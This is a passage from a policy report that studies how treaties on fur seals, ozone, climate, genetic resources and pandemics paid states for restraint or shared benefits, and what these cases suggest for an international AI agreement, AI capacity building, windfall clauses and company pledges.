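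Humain's next order could be used to test whether chips can be traded for restraint. The 2027 shipments still depend on final agreements, so Washington could offer more chips, or a guaranteed delivery schedule, in return for a verified limit on the size of Humain's training runs. If Humain accepted, the deal would be the first known evidence of what an AI developer will take in exchange for restraint. A refusal would also be informative, especially if Humain accepted every other security condition.

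## Payment and sharing schemes in other treaties

Governments have paid one another for restraint in other fields, although the United States did not ask for it in its chip deals. States that owned seals paid others to stop hunting them at sea, and rich countries paid poorer ones to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Other treaties promise developing countries money for climate policy, or a share of what companies earn from plants, microbes and viruses. The record of these schemes helps show whether promising benefits in an AI bargain would persuade states to join, and whether the benefits would then arrive.

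### A share of the sealskins

Most northern fur seals breed on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States acquired with Alaska in 1867. On land, hunters could pick out surplus young males. Canadian and Japanese crews had little or no access to breeding islands, so they shot seals at sea, where they killed many nursing females and lost many carcasses. By 1911 the Pribilof herd had fallen from around two million animals to a few hundred thousand at most.

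In 1897, the United States, Japan and Russia signed a convention to protect fur seals. According to the International Environmental Agreements Database Project's *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*, it could not take effect without Britain, which handled Canada's foreign relations, and Britain rejected it.

All four powers signed a new convention on 7 July 1911. Article X required the United States to give Canada and Japan 15 percent each of the sealskins it took on its islands every year (NOAA, *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, 1911), so both would get skins without sending out ships. Russia made a similar promise about its own smaller herd, and the United States advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each against future deliveries.

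The parties also closed their ports to anyone hunting seals at sea (Article II) and barred imports of skins taken that way (Article III), according to the treaty text on govinfo, the US government's document archive. The four powers controlled the main markets for sealskin, including London, so a crew under another country's flag would have struggled to sell its catch.

The two hunting nations joined because of this promise, and the payers largely kept it. The US congressional committee handling the treaty bill reported that experts expected the herd to grow rapidly (US Congress). In 1912 Congress suspended most commercial killing for five years, and the convention provided for cash payments when there were no skins to share. By 1940 the herd had grown to well over a million seals. Japan then gave notice that it would leave, complaining that the seals damaged its fisheries, and the convention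 ended in 1941. A 1957 successor kept the ban on hunting at sea and set up a joint commission.

The payments lasted partly because restraint funded them by enlarging the herd, which meant more skins for everyone. The United States would have lost far more than 30 percent of its harvest if hunting at sea had resumed. Japan and Canada could also send ships out again fairly quickly, which gave the Americans a continuing reason to pay. A state that has given up its AI researchers and data centres could not as easily threaten to resume AI development.

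### The ozone fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol requires its members to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, beginning with the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but created no dedicated fund to help them. China and India, where hundreds of millions of households did not yet own a refrigerator, stayed out of the treaty and asked for money and technology.

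In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and agreed to add up to $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

That sequence is good evidence that the fund mattered, since both governments had made money a condition of joining. But the protocol also restricts members' trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so countries that stayed out had fewer trading partners as more countries joined. Both the fund and the trade restrictions gave China and India a reason to join, and the dates alone cannot show which mattered more. Cabinet papers from Beijing and New Delhi might show this if they recorded whether ministers worried more about conversion costs or lost exports.

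The fund pays agreed incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, and the new process saves it $500,000, the fund would pay $2.5 million. It would not pay for an upgrade the owner had already planned, or compensate a country for an industry it might have built.

This rule makes the total cost fairly predictable. For the 2027–2029 budget, the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026) started from the dates by which countries must end their use of each chemical, then estimated the cost of eliminating the remaining use that qualifies for support. Countries must stop using hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs, by 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment.

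Paying people to stop an activity can encourage others to start it. The fund limited this danger by refusing to pay for the conversion of any production capacity installed after 25 July 1995, so nobody could profit by building a factory in order to close it. Justen worries that states might speed up their AI programmes to have something to trade, so an AI agreement should include a similar cut-off date.

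Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose a decision on the other. Donors split the budget using the scale that sets their United Nations dues, so each owes a specific amount.

The donors have paid most of those bills, and the largest early arrears came from former Soviet states whose economies had collapsed. Budgets before 2024 averaged about $500 million per three-year period, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). The 2024–2026 budget was just under $1 billion, the largest so far (IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*). Budgets since 1991 total more than $5 billion. Estimates for 2027–2029 range from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to a July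 2026 meeting report by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The parties were due to negotiate the figure in November (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

Developing countries ended almost all CFC production and use by 2010, and every UN member state has joined the protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. Some factories cheated, however. In the 2010s, scientists used air-monitoring stations to detect new emissions of a banned CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. Air monitoring could not detect a secret AI training run in this way.

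The protocol also protects recipients if the money does not arrive. A developing country that cannot meet its targets for lack of funding can notify the other parties, who must then decide what to do. Until they decide, they may not begin non-compliance proceedings against it.

The fund's designers had some advantages that AI negotiators would lack. DuPont and other chemical companies could earn money from substitutes, and rich countries feared skin cancer among their own people. The fund also cost little, since even its largest budget comes to about $330 million a year, less than 1 percent of the climate finance that rich countries have promised.

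### Climate money

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, developed countries set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. By the OECD's count, they reached $83.3 billion in 2020 and first passed the goal in 2022, with $115.9 billion. Much of this money was loans, and the total also includes private investment that public funds helped to attract.

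The goal was collective, so no country owed a particular share, and governments had not settled in advance what would count toward it. A government could therefore support the goal and still leave others to meet it. The next goal, agreed in 2024, is $300 billion a year by 2035, and it also assigns no national shares.

Governments set up the Green Climate Fund in 2010 to channel some of this money, and its history shows that a country can pay much less than it pledges. The United States pledged $3 billion in 2014 and another $3 billion in 2023. It had paid $2 billion by 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled the other $4 billion. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's board, much as they do in the ozone fund, so they decide together how to spend the money, but the board cannot make a legislature provide it.

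Newer funds have attracted less money. In 2022, governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage, which helps poor countries recover from climate disasters. Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks these funds, counts $817 million in pledges to it, of which only $16 million came in 2025. Developing countries hold 14 of its 26 board seats, and the fund will seek its first regular replenishment in 2027. At the November 2026 climate conference, donors pledged $50.2 million to the older Adaptation Fund, about a sixth of its yearly goal, according to UA.News' *Кліматичний фонд зібрав лише $50,2 млн на конференції ООН*. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing.

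The promise of finance probably helped bring nearly every country into the 2015 Paris Agreement. But each member sets its own emissions target, so joining required little restraint beyond what governments had already chosen. Many poorer countries made part of their targets conditional on foreign money, and a shortfall gives them a reason to do less.

Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that developed countries also missed their target of providing at least $20 billion a year for biodiversity by 2025. At the October 2026 biodiversity summit in Yerevan, delegates argued hardest over whether emerging economies should pay too. They agreed to let countries that want to become donors "signal interest" in confidential talks. The same question would arise at an AI fund's first session, because UN bodies usually count both China and the Gulf states as developing countries.

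### Plants, microbes and the files made from them

Other treaties are based on access and benefit-sharing, under which the user of a resource owes its provider something in return. The 1993 Convention on Biological Diversity applied this principle to genetic resources, such as a plant that yields a medicine. The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, added a procedure under which a company or researcher must get the providing country's permission before collecting a sample and agree on a share of any benefits.

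Nagoya has produced many permits but no large, predictable flow of money. By the Indian government's count, only 34 countries had issued certificates of compliance by late 2025, and India had issued more than half of the roughly 6,300 total. The certificates record permissions, not what providers earned. The United States, home to many biotechnology companies, belongs to neither treaty.

Genetic sequencing weakened the scheme further. Once a laboratory uploads a plant's DNA sequence, other researchers can often work from that file, known as digital sequence information, instead of the plant. The obligation to share benefits can then disappear unless the original contract covered the data. The three main public databases record 34 million downloads a year, but only 16 percent of their sequences are labeled with a country of origin (Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits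 Corporate Payments* (2026)). A researcher may also combine thousands of sequences in one project. Licks Attorneys' *Digital Sequence Information, Benefit-sharing, And IP* (2026) points out that negotiating a separate contract for each would be impractical.

In 2024 governments created a pooled scheme, the Cali Fund. Companies that use genetic sequence data pay according to their size instead of tracing each sequence to its source. The suggested rate is 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue, so a company with $1 billion in revenue and $100 million in profit would pay $1 million either way. The rate applies to companies that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit (Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI*). Half the money would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

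The fund's designers hoped for about $1 billion a year. By the end of 2025 one British company, TierraViva AI, had paid in $1,000. The fund had earned $7 in interest, paid $10 in fees and distributed nothing, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026). By 10 November 2026 five small companies had brought total receipts to $10,588, about 0.001 percent of the amount hoped for each year. Two more British companies have said they will contribute (Defra's *COP17*).

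The simplest explanation is that payment is voluntary. A company that pays bears a cost that its competitors avoid, and no country has passed a law that rewards contributors, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*. Companies also fear paying twice, because Brazil and India already require payments under national law and it is unclear whether a receipt from the Cali Fund would satisfy those requirements. The European Union opposes compulsory contributions (News.at's *UNO-Artenschutzkonferenz*). The Yerevan summit postponed the main rules until 2028. The draft decision in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* reaffirmed the suggested rates and proposed a working group.

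Estimates suggest that the fund's revenue depends heavily on whether contributors are compelled to pay. A June 2026 study by the London School of Economics identified 21,690 potential contributors. If all of them paid the suggested rates, the fund would receive about $3.65 billion a year. Another estimate, which allows for uneven participation, is $929 million.

### Viruses for vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) has run a more successful exchange for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu virus to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to buy. WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share flu viruses through WHO's laboratory network, and companies that use the network together contribute about $28 million a year. Vaccine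 makers that receive the samples also sign contracts with WHO that typically reserve at least a tenth of their output in a future flu pandemic.

Most of the annual contributions have arrived, and more than a dozen vaccine makers have signed. But there has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether governments would let local factories export vaccine while their own citizens were waiting for it. The framework also covers physical samples much better than sequence data.

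WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its central exchange for a later annex. Under that exchange, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 percent of their production, at least half of it as a donation.

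The negotiators missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 WHO's members gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival plans from the African group and the European Union. Both include a laboratory network and legally binding contracts, but they differ on where data should be held and when a user's obligations begin. Another dispute is whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms that WHO would use in later talks with each company. More than 80 countries had proposed standard contracts by December 2025. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that almost every regional bloc demanded binding contracts when talks resumed in September 2026.

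Sequence data is a problem here too, because developed countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously, and WHO cannot hold a company to a contract if it does not know that the company used the data (Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). Some delegations would leave influenza out of the annex, which could keep it under the 2011 framework (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO*).

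The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with reports of significant progress but no final text. Three more rounds will follow between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that members still aim to finish by May 2027. Countries cannot sign and ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. The United States left WHO in January 2026, so the annex might not bind some of the largest drug companies.

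### What sequence data implies for AI

Training data, like genetic sequences, is hard to trace once it has been used. A country might offer hospital records or recordings of local languages in return for better AI services. Its bargaining power is greatest before it hands the data over. Once a developer has trained a model on millions of documents, nobody can reliably say how much of an answer came from one country's data, and removing that data's influence is very hard. The country would do better to fix a price in advance or claim a share of revenue than to rely on payments that depend on tracing its data.

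Published model weights spread much as published sequences do, and a supplier cannot ask for restraint from users it cannot identify. Hosted access avoids this problem because every user needs an account.

### What an AI fund could copy

| Scheme | Exchange | Who pays | Trigger | Enforcement | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals, 1911 | End of hunting at sea for skins | States with seal islands | Each season's harvest | Closed ports and import ban | Largely kept until 1941 |
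| Ozone fund | Phase-out for conversion costs | Developed states, by UN scale | Approved projects | Trade limits on outsiders | Mostly paid, now about $330 million a year |
| Climate finance | Money for climate action | Developed states, no fixed shares | Collective yearly goal | None | First goal met two years late |
| Nagoya Protocol | Samples for a share of benefits | Users of samples | Permission to collect | National laws | Many permits, no large flow of money |
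| Cali Fund | Sequence data for payments | Companies, voluntarily | Profit or revenue | None | $10,588 by November 2026 |
| Influenza framework | Virus samples for money and vaccines | Drug and test makers | Use of WHO's network | Contracts with WHO | Yearly money mostly paid, vaccines untested |
| Pandemic annex | Pathogens and data for vaccines | Manufacturers | Still under negotiation | Contracts, terms disputed | None yet |

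The schemes that delivered what they promised specified what each payer owed and what event made the payment due. The two that paid for restraint also denied outsiders access to a market they needed. A joint board seems to matter less, since the ozone fund and the Green Climate Fund both have one but only the ozone fund has been paid reliably. Seven schemes are too few to separate the effect of these features from that of the low cost of saving seals or replacing CFCs.

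An AI fund could adopt the incremental-cost rule for some expenses. If a country agreed to buy run-only chips, the fund could pay any extra cost over ordinary chips, along with the cost of inspections. A cut-off date would exclude training clusters that a country built after negotiations began. The fund could not use the incremental-cost rule to price a lost chance of reaching the frontier, because nobody knows what that chance is worth. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because a refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold, whereas for many governments a hosted model is a poorer substitute for one they control.

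The double-majority rule would be easy to copy and would give recipients a say over which models and services the fund bought. Assessed shares would be harder to agree on, because the United States would probably owe the most. Negotiators could also copy the reserve for China and India by having the fund grow when a named country joins.

Trade measures are the feature AI suppliers are best placed to copy, and O'Keefe and Belfield have already proposed a version for chips. In the ozone case, non-members could still buy CFCs from one another, but they were losing access to most of the world market. If Chinese chipmakers sold freely to non-members, trade restrictions under an AI agreement would be a much weaker threat.

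A modest fund for run-only chips could test whether donors keep paying before anyone gave up a frontier programme. The second three-year budget would be more informative than the first, because by then recipients would have changed their purchases and the donors' governments might have changed too. The Cali Fund could provide a test sooner. If some countries make payments to it compulsory before the 2028 summit, and their companies start paying while companies elsewhere do not, that would be strong evidence that the lack of a legal obligation had been holding payments back.

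## The AI divide, capacity building and company pledges

The ozone fund could calculate the cost of its help because engineers knew what it cost to convert a refrigerator factory. An AI fund would first have to find out what poorer countries need. Many of these countries lack the electricity, internet connections and trained staff to use a model built elsewhere. Governments, UN agencies and companies have promised to supply some of these resources without asking for restraint in return.

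### How wide the gap is

The gap is much wider in hardware than in use. Developing economies have less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, and the 24 poorest have less than 0.1 percent, according to World Bank figures in Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). Those 24 countries have roughly 8 percent of the world's people, so their capacity per person is less than an eightieth of the world average. The World Bank counts China as a developing economy, so the share held by the other developing economies is smaller still. The United States and China account for most of the world's AI compute and notable models.

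| Measure | Leading countries | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | About $700 billion by five American companies in 2026 | Sub-Saharan Africa's entire yearly output is about $2 trillion |
| AI use | North America 30% | Sub-Saharan Africa 9%, South Asia 8% |

The figures for AI use come from Microsoft, which tracks activity on Windows devices and adjusts for phones, so they are least certain in countries where most people go online by phone. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* (2026) finds that technology workers adopt AI first and other occupations follow. AI's spread to other occupations is well advanced in rich countries but has barely started in the poorest.

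### What AI could add to poorer economies

The IMF paper *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI could raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of workers or firms that adopt it, and the saving on each task. As an invented example, if AI could help with 20 percent of tasks, 10 percent of firms used it, and it cut the cost of those tasks by 10 percent, productivity would rise by 0.2 percent. If half of firms used it, the rise would be 1 percent.

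Schindler and colleagues expect AI to raise the region's productivity by only 0.2 percent over ten years under current conditions, compared with about 1 percent in Europe. About four-fifths of African jobs, many of them in farming and informal services, involve little that today's AI can do. With fast adoption and better electricity, internet access and skills, the productivity gain could reach 2.1 percent. The region's economy would then be about 4 percent larger after a decade, or roughly $80 billion a year at its present size.

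The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) is more optimistic, suggesting that developing countries could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century if they quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. This can hardly refer to income, since a century of growth at 2 percent a year would multiply income about sevenfold. The claim is more plausible for particular services, such as medical screening in places with few doctors.

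Both institutions say the gains depend on things that a supplier of models does not normally provide. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. For a country where many people lack electricity, free access to the best model would be a poor reward for restraint, and a power line might be worth much more.

### Whether the gap could become permanent

Some fear the gap will become permanent because AI might speed up its own development, so that the leader's advantage keeps growing. Poorer countries might also lose their usual route out of poverty. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) warns that automation could reduce the advantage of cheap labour, which these countries have relied on to industrialise. The IMF paper adds that skilled people leave countries with little computing power, which makes it harder for those countries to build more.

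An income gap between two countries closes only if the poorer one grows faster. A country with a tenth of the leader's income would catch up in about 80 years if it grew at 5 percent a year and the leader at 2 percent. If AI raised the leader's growth to 6 percent and the poorer country's to 5.5 percent, the poorer country would gain from AI but fall further behind every year.

The opposing argument is that countries can benefit from AI without owning the best systems. In Daily Sabah's *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era*, the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers". He favours cheap tools adapted to local conditions. Voice calls on basic phones could bring these tools to people who can't read. Sub-Saharan Africa avoided most of the cost of fixed telephone lines by adopting mobile phones,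 and became a world leader in mobile payments. According to Schindler and colleagues, AI tools such as farming advice by text message have already raised some farmers' yields and incomes by more than 10 percent.

Mobile phones also show that infrastructure has to come first, since they spread after companies had built masts and people could charge a handset. A study cited in the IMF paper found that employment in connected areas rose by 4 to 10 percent when undersea internet cables reached Africa. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian points out that heavy public debt leaves many governments little money for costly AI programmes. He thinks they can still adopt AI by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use.

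The IMF estimates cannot settle the dispute because they are based on tasks that AI can do now and leave out AI that improves itself. Both sides could also be right. Clinics and schools in Kenya could use AI almost as widely as those in Canada while a few foreign companies pulled further ahead in developing it. A nonproliferation bargain could help spread the use of AI, but it would make those companies' lead harder to reverse.

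The best evidence on permanence would be growth records from after AI has automated more of AI research, but these would come too late for a government deciding whether to sign. A government could learn sooner what it lacks most by giving some districts free access to a strong model, others better power and internet connections, and a third group both. If free access alone improved services nearly as much as the combination, a supplier's offer of models would be worth more than the World Bank and IMF work implies.

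### What the United Nations has agreed

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, neither of which required anyone to pay. The first, drafted by the United States and adopted in March, encouraged members to help developing countries benefit from safe AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The second, drafted by China and adopted in July with more than 140 co-sponsors, focused on capacity building, which means help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI itself.

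In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which United Nations (2026) describes as a platform for all governments to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports 2,200 participants from over 100 countries and says the next session is expected in New York in 2027.

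The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, reports that organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during the preparations, and that governments were the only group to put capacity building first. This suggests that offering capacity building would help a supplier persuade many countries to sign an agreement. But the organisers did not ask governments what they would give up in return.

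The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, used its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) to ask for financing and measurable progress. In February, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already proposed a fund to pay for skills, data, affordable computing and local AI industries. Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026) gives the fund's target as $3 billion but names no donors. Any payments by governments or companies since then have attracted little notice.

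Three billion dollars equals about a day and a half of the planned 2026 spending of the five largest American investors in AI infrastructure. It comes to 44 cents for each of the 6.8 billion people in low-income and developing countries. It could still train regulators or buy computing time for universities, but it could not build the power supply that many countries need.

### The New Delhi Declaration and national programmes

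Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at India's AI summit in February 2026, according to The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026). The declaration calls for countries to share AI equitably, and its seven pillars include using AI for social good. The two main suppliers of AI have therefore endorsed wider access, but the declaration is voluntary and does not entitle any country to a particular model or number of chips.

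China announced an AI capacity-building plan in September 2024 and promised ten training courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Its World AI Cooperation Organisation is another channel for help. The number of courses or founding members does not show whether officials used what they learned, and neither programme has a well-known independent evaluation.

India has made 38,000 AI chips available to its own companies and researchers at subsidised rates of less than a dollar an hour. This is actual spending on computing power, but it mostly benefits India. In *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill and Vilas Dhar, head of an American foundation, argue that chips in Hyderabad do little for a researcher in Accra unless the two countries agree on who may use them, when, and how to share the results.

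Gill and Dhar suggest copying the network that processes data from the particle physics laboratory CERN. It links 170 computing centres in 42 countries and serves more than 12,000 scientists. An AI version would be harder to run under a nonproliferation bargain. Physicists can share computers without much concern about what others run on them, but the operators of an AI network would have to check that nobody was using donated computing time for a forbidden training run.

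Plans for AI hardware in Africa are much smaller than those in the Gulf. In 2025 Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and about 12,000 more over several years, including in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The total is about 3 percent of the 500,000 chips the UAE could buy in one year under its American deal. African governments also backed a $60 billion AI fund at a summit in Kigali in April 2025, and the UAE promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa that November. Both figures are targets or pledges rather than money spent.

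| Programme | Promise | Known delivery | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions and Dialogue | Cooperation and capacity building | A scientific panel and a first meeting | None known of effects on capacity |
| Secretary-General's fund | $3 billion target | No widely reported payments | None possible without spending |
| New Delhi Declaration | Equitable access | 86 endorsements | None known |
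| China's programmes | Courses and cooperation | Training and a new organisation | No well-known independent one |
| India's chips | Cheap computing | 38,000 chips offered | None known of benefits abroad |
| Cassava's data centres | About 15,000 chips | Partly built | None known |

### What trials of AI tools have found

The best evaluations are of individual tools. In 2024 World Bank researchers tested an after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. After six weeks, pupils who had been offered a place scored clearly higher in English than those who had not. In a 2025 study of about 40,000 patient visits at clinics in Kenya, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, which did not establish that patients recovered better.

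In a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, researchers gave some of them an AI adviser through WhatsApp and found no average effect on their businesses. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15 percent, while the others did about 8 percent worse, apparently because the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. Access alone can therefore widen gaps within a country.

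These trials took place where people had phones or computers and somebody to support them. They are good evidence that a hosted model can help a school or clinic that already works, but weaker evidence about what a supplier could achieve in a village without power, or whether a national programme would keep working after the researchers left.

### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also share their profits directly. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), whose lead author later wrote Chips for Peace, proposed that AI companies bind themselves to donate part of any extremely large future profits. A company would sign while such profits were still unlikely, so the promise would cost it little at the time. The 2020 report set out an illustrative schedule that works like income tax, with higher rates on higher bands of profit. The bands are based on a company's yearly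 pre-tax profit as a share of world economic output.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band that the company owes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company makes a profit of $3 trillion, or 2.5 percent of that output. The company owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1 percent of the next $1.08 trillion, which is $10.8 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $1.8 trillion, which is $360 billion. The total is $370.8 billion, or about 12 percent of its profit. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe $800 million, and one that reinvested everything and reported no profit would owe nothing.

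O'Keefe and colleagues found no company whose profits had ever reached the 20 percent band. They calculated that a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 would face an expected cost of about $649 million when it signed. Their legal argument relies on this cost being low, because American courts let directors give away modest sums that might benefit the company through goodwill. The argument weakens as enormous profits become more likely, so signing may be hardest for the companies whose promises would matter most.

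The contract would be between the company and a body that distributes the money. That body could sue for payment, but a foreign government normally could not unless the contract gave it that right. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a company might avoid payment through accounting or by moving profits to a subsidiary. They propose including affiliated companies in the contract and requiring combined accounts, but admit that a company determined to break its promise would remain a problem.

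Taxation might be fairer, since elected governments would decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, but point out that taxes mostly benefit citizens of the country that collects them, whereas a donation could go abroad. The larger difficulty for a state weighing a nonproliferation bargain is that the clause requires large payments only after one company has captured more than 1 percent of world output. By then, a state that had held back could do little if the company or its government refused to pay. No leading AI developer is publicly known to have signed such a clause.

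### From OpenAI's profit cap to a foundation's shares

In 2019 OpenAI adopted a limit on investors' returns that resembled a windfall clause. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent would receive whatever was left after investors reached their limits.

OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Investors received ordinary shares, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. The foundation also received the right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold after 15 years. New investment can reduce the foundation's percentage but may still increase the value of its shares.

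The new arrangement gives the nonprofit more than the old cap would have if the company has ordinary success, but less in the extreme case that the Windfall Clause was meant for. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old cap would have let investors take $1 trillion in total. If the company turned out to be worth exactly that, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but a 26 percent stake would be worth $260 billion. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap, while the stake would be worth $2.6 trillion, before counting any extra shares.

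The foundation said it would initially commit $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee the foundation and can act if it neglects its charitable purpose. Kenya's government cannot demand a share of the money, and the foundation could spend all of it in the United States without breaking a promise to Kenya.

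### Promises by Anthropic and others

A trust can choose most of Anthropic's board but has no claim on the company's profits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Employees have also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company promised to match. Such pledges generally become binding only when donors transfer the assets or sign a contract, and donors choose which causes to support.

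Other companies have promised investment or help with particular services. Microsoft said in February 2026 that it was on course to invest $50 billion in the Global South by the end of the decade. That could bring data centres and connections to countries that lack them, but as commercial investment it will favour places with paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics, starting in Rwanda. That is $50,000 per clinic, which is useful to a clinic but very little for a national government.

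The 2020 report also outlined a Windfall Trust, one of three possible systems for distributing the money. A nonprofit with the same name now studies policies for spreading AI's gains, but no AI company is known to have promised it a share of profits. The nonprofit can help governments design a fund, but it cannot yet provide them with income from one.

| Promise | Who can enforce it | Who receives the money | Could a government count on it? |
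|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The distributing body, if a company signs | Recipients chosen under the contract | Not unless the contract names it |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Two American attorneys general | Causes the foundation selects | No, though the shares already exist |
| Anthropic founders' and staff pledges | Usually nobody before a transfer or contract | Causes the donors select | No |
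| Microsoft's investment | Partners with signed contracts | Projects and their owners | Only for a contracted project |
| Windfall Trust | Nobody, since no company is known to owe it money | Nobody yet | No |

A company could make a more useful offer by giving shares now to an independent trust whose rules entitle members of an AI agreement to the income. The members would need the right to sue, and the company's home government would have to promise not to freeze payments. But the shares might pay nothing for years, so a government that needed electricity would also want a fixed yearly sum. If a company signed one such contract and kept paying through a bad year, negotiators would have better evidence than any pledge has given them so far.

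## Whether a two-tier regime can be legitimate

A state could receive all the chips and money its suppliers promised and still resent an agreement that bars it from doing things they may do. Governments have argued over this kind of inequality since the 1960s, because the NPT lets five members keep nuclear weapons and prohibits all the others from having them. Some critics call this arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

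### From nuclear apartheid to AI

Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, made the best-known use of the phrase "nuclear apartheid" in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), published a few months after India's nuclear tests of May 1998. He used it to describe unequal protection. He argued that nuclear weapons, whether a country's own or an ally's, protected the Americas, Europe, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and that only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* had already used the phrase in February 1998 to criticise American sanctions on Pakistan.

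Singh objected that the rules were unequal, because India would have to give up weapons that five other states relied on. He also objected to a rule made without India's consent, because negotiators of the 1996 test-ban treaty made its entry into force depend on India and 43 other states after India had said it could not join. His third objection was that the 1995 extension of the NPT made the inequality permanent. He wrote that India could have kept its nuclear option undeclared in a world that had not formally legitimised nuclear weapons.

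A critic in Himal Southasian replied that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, and that principled arguments about nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the tests. If the critic is right, Singh's essay is better evidence of the arguments India expected to persuade other governments than of why it tested.

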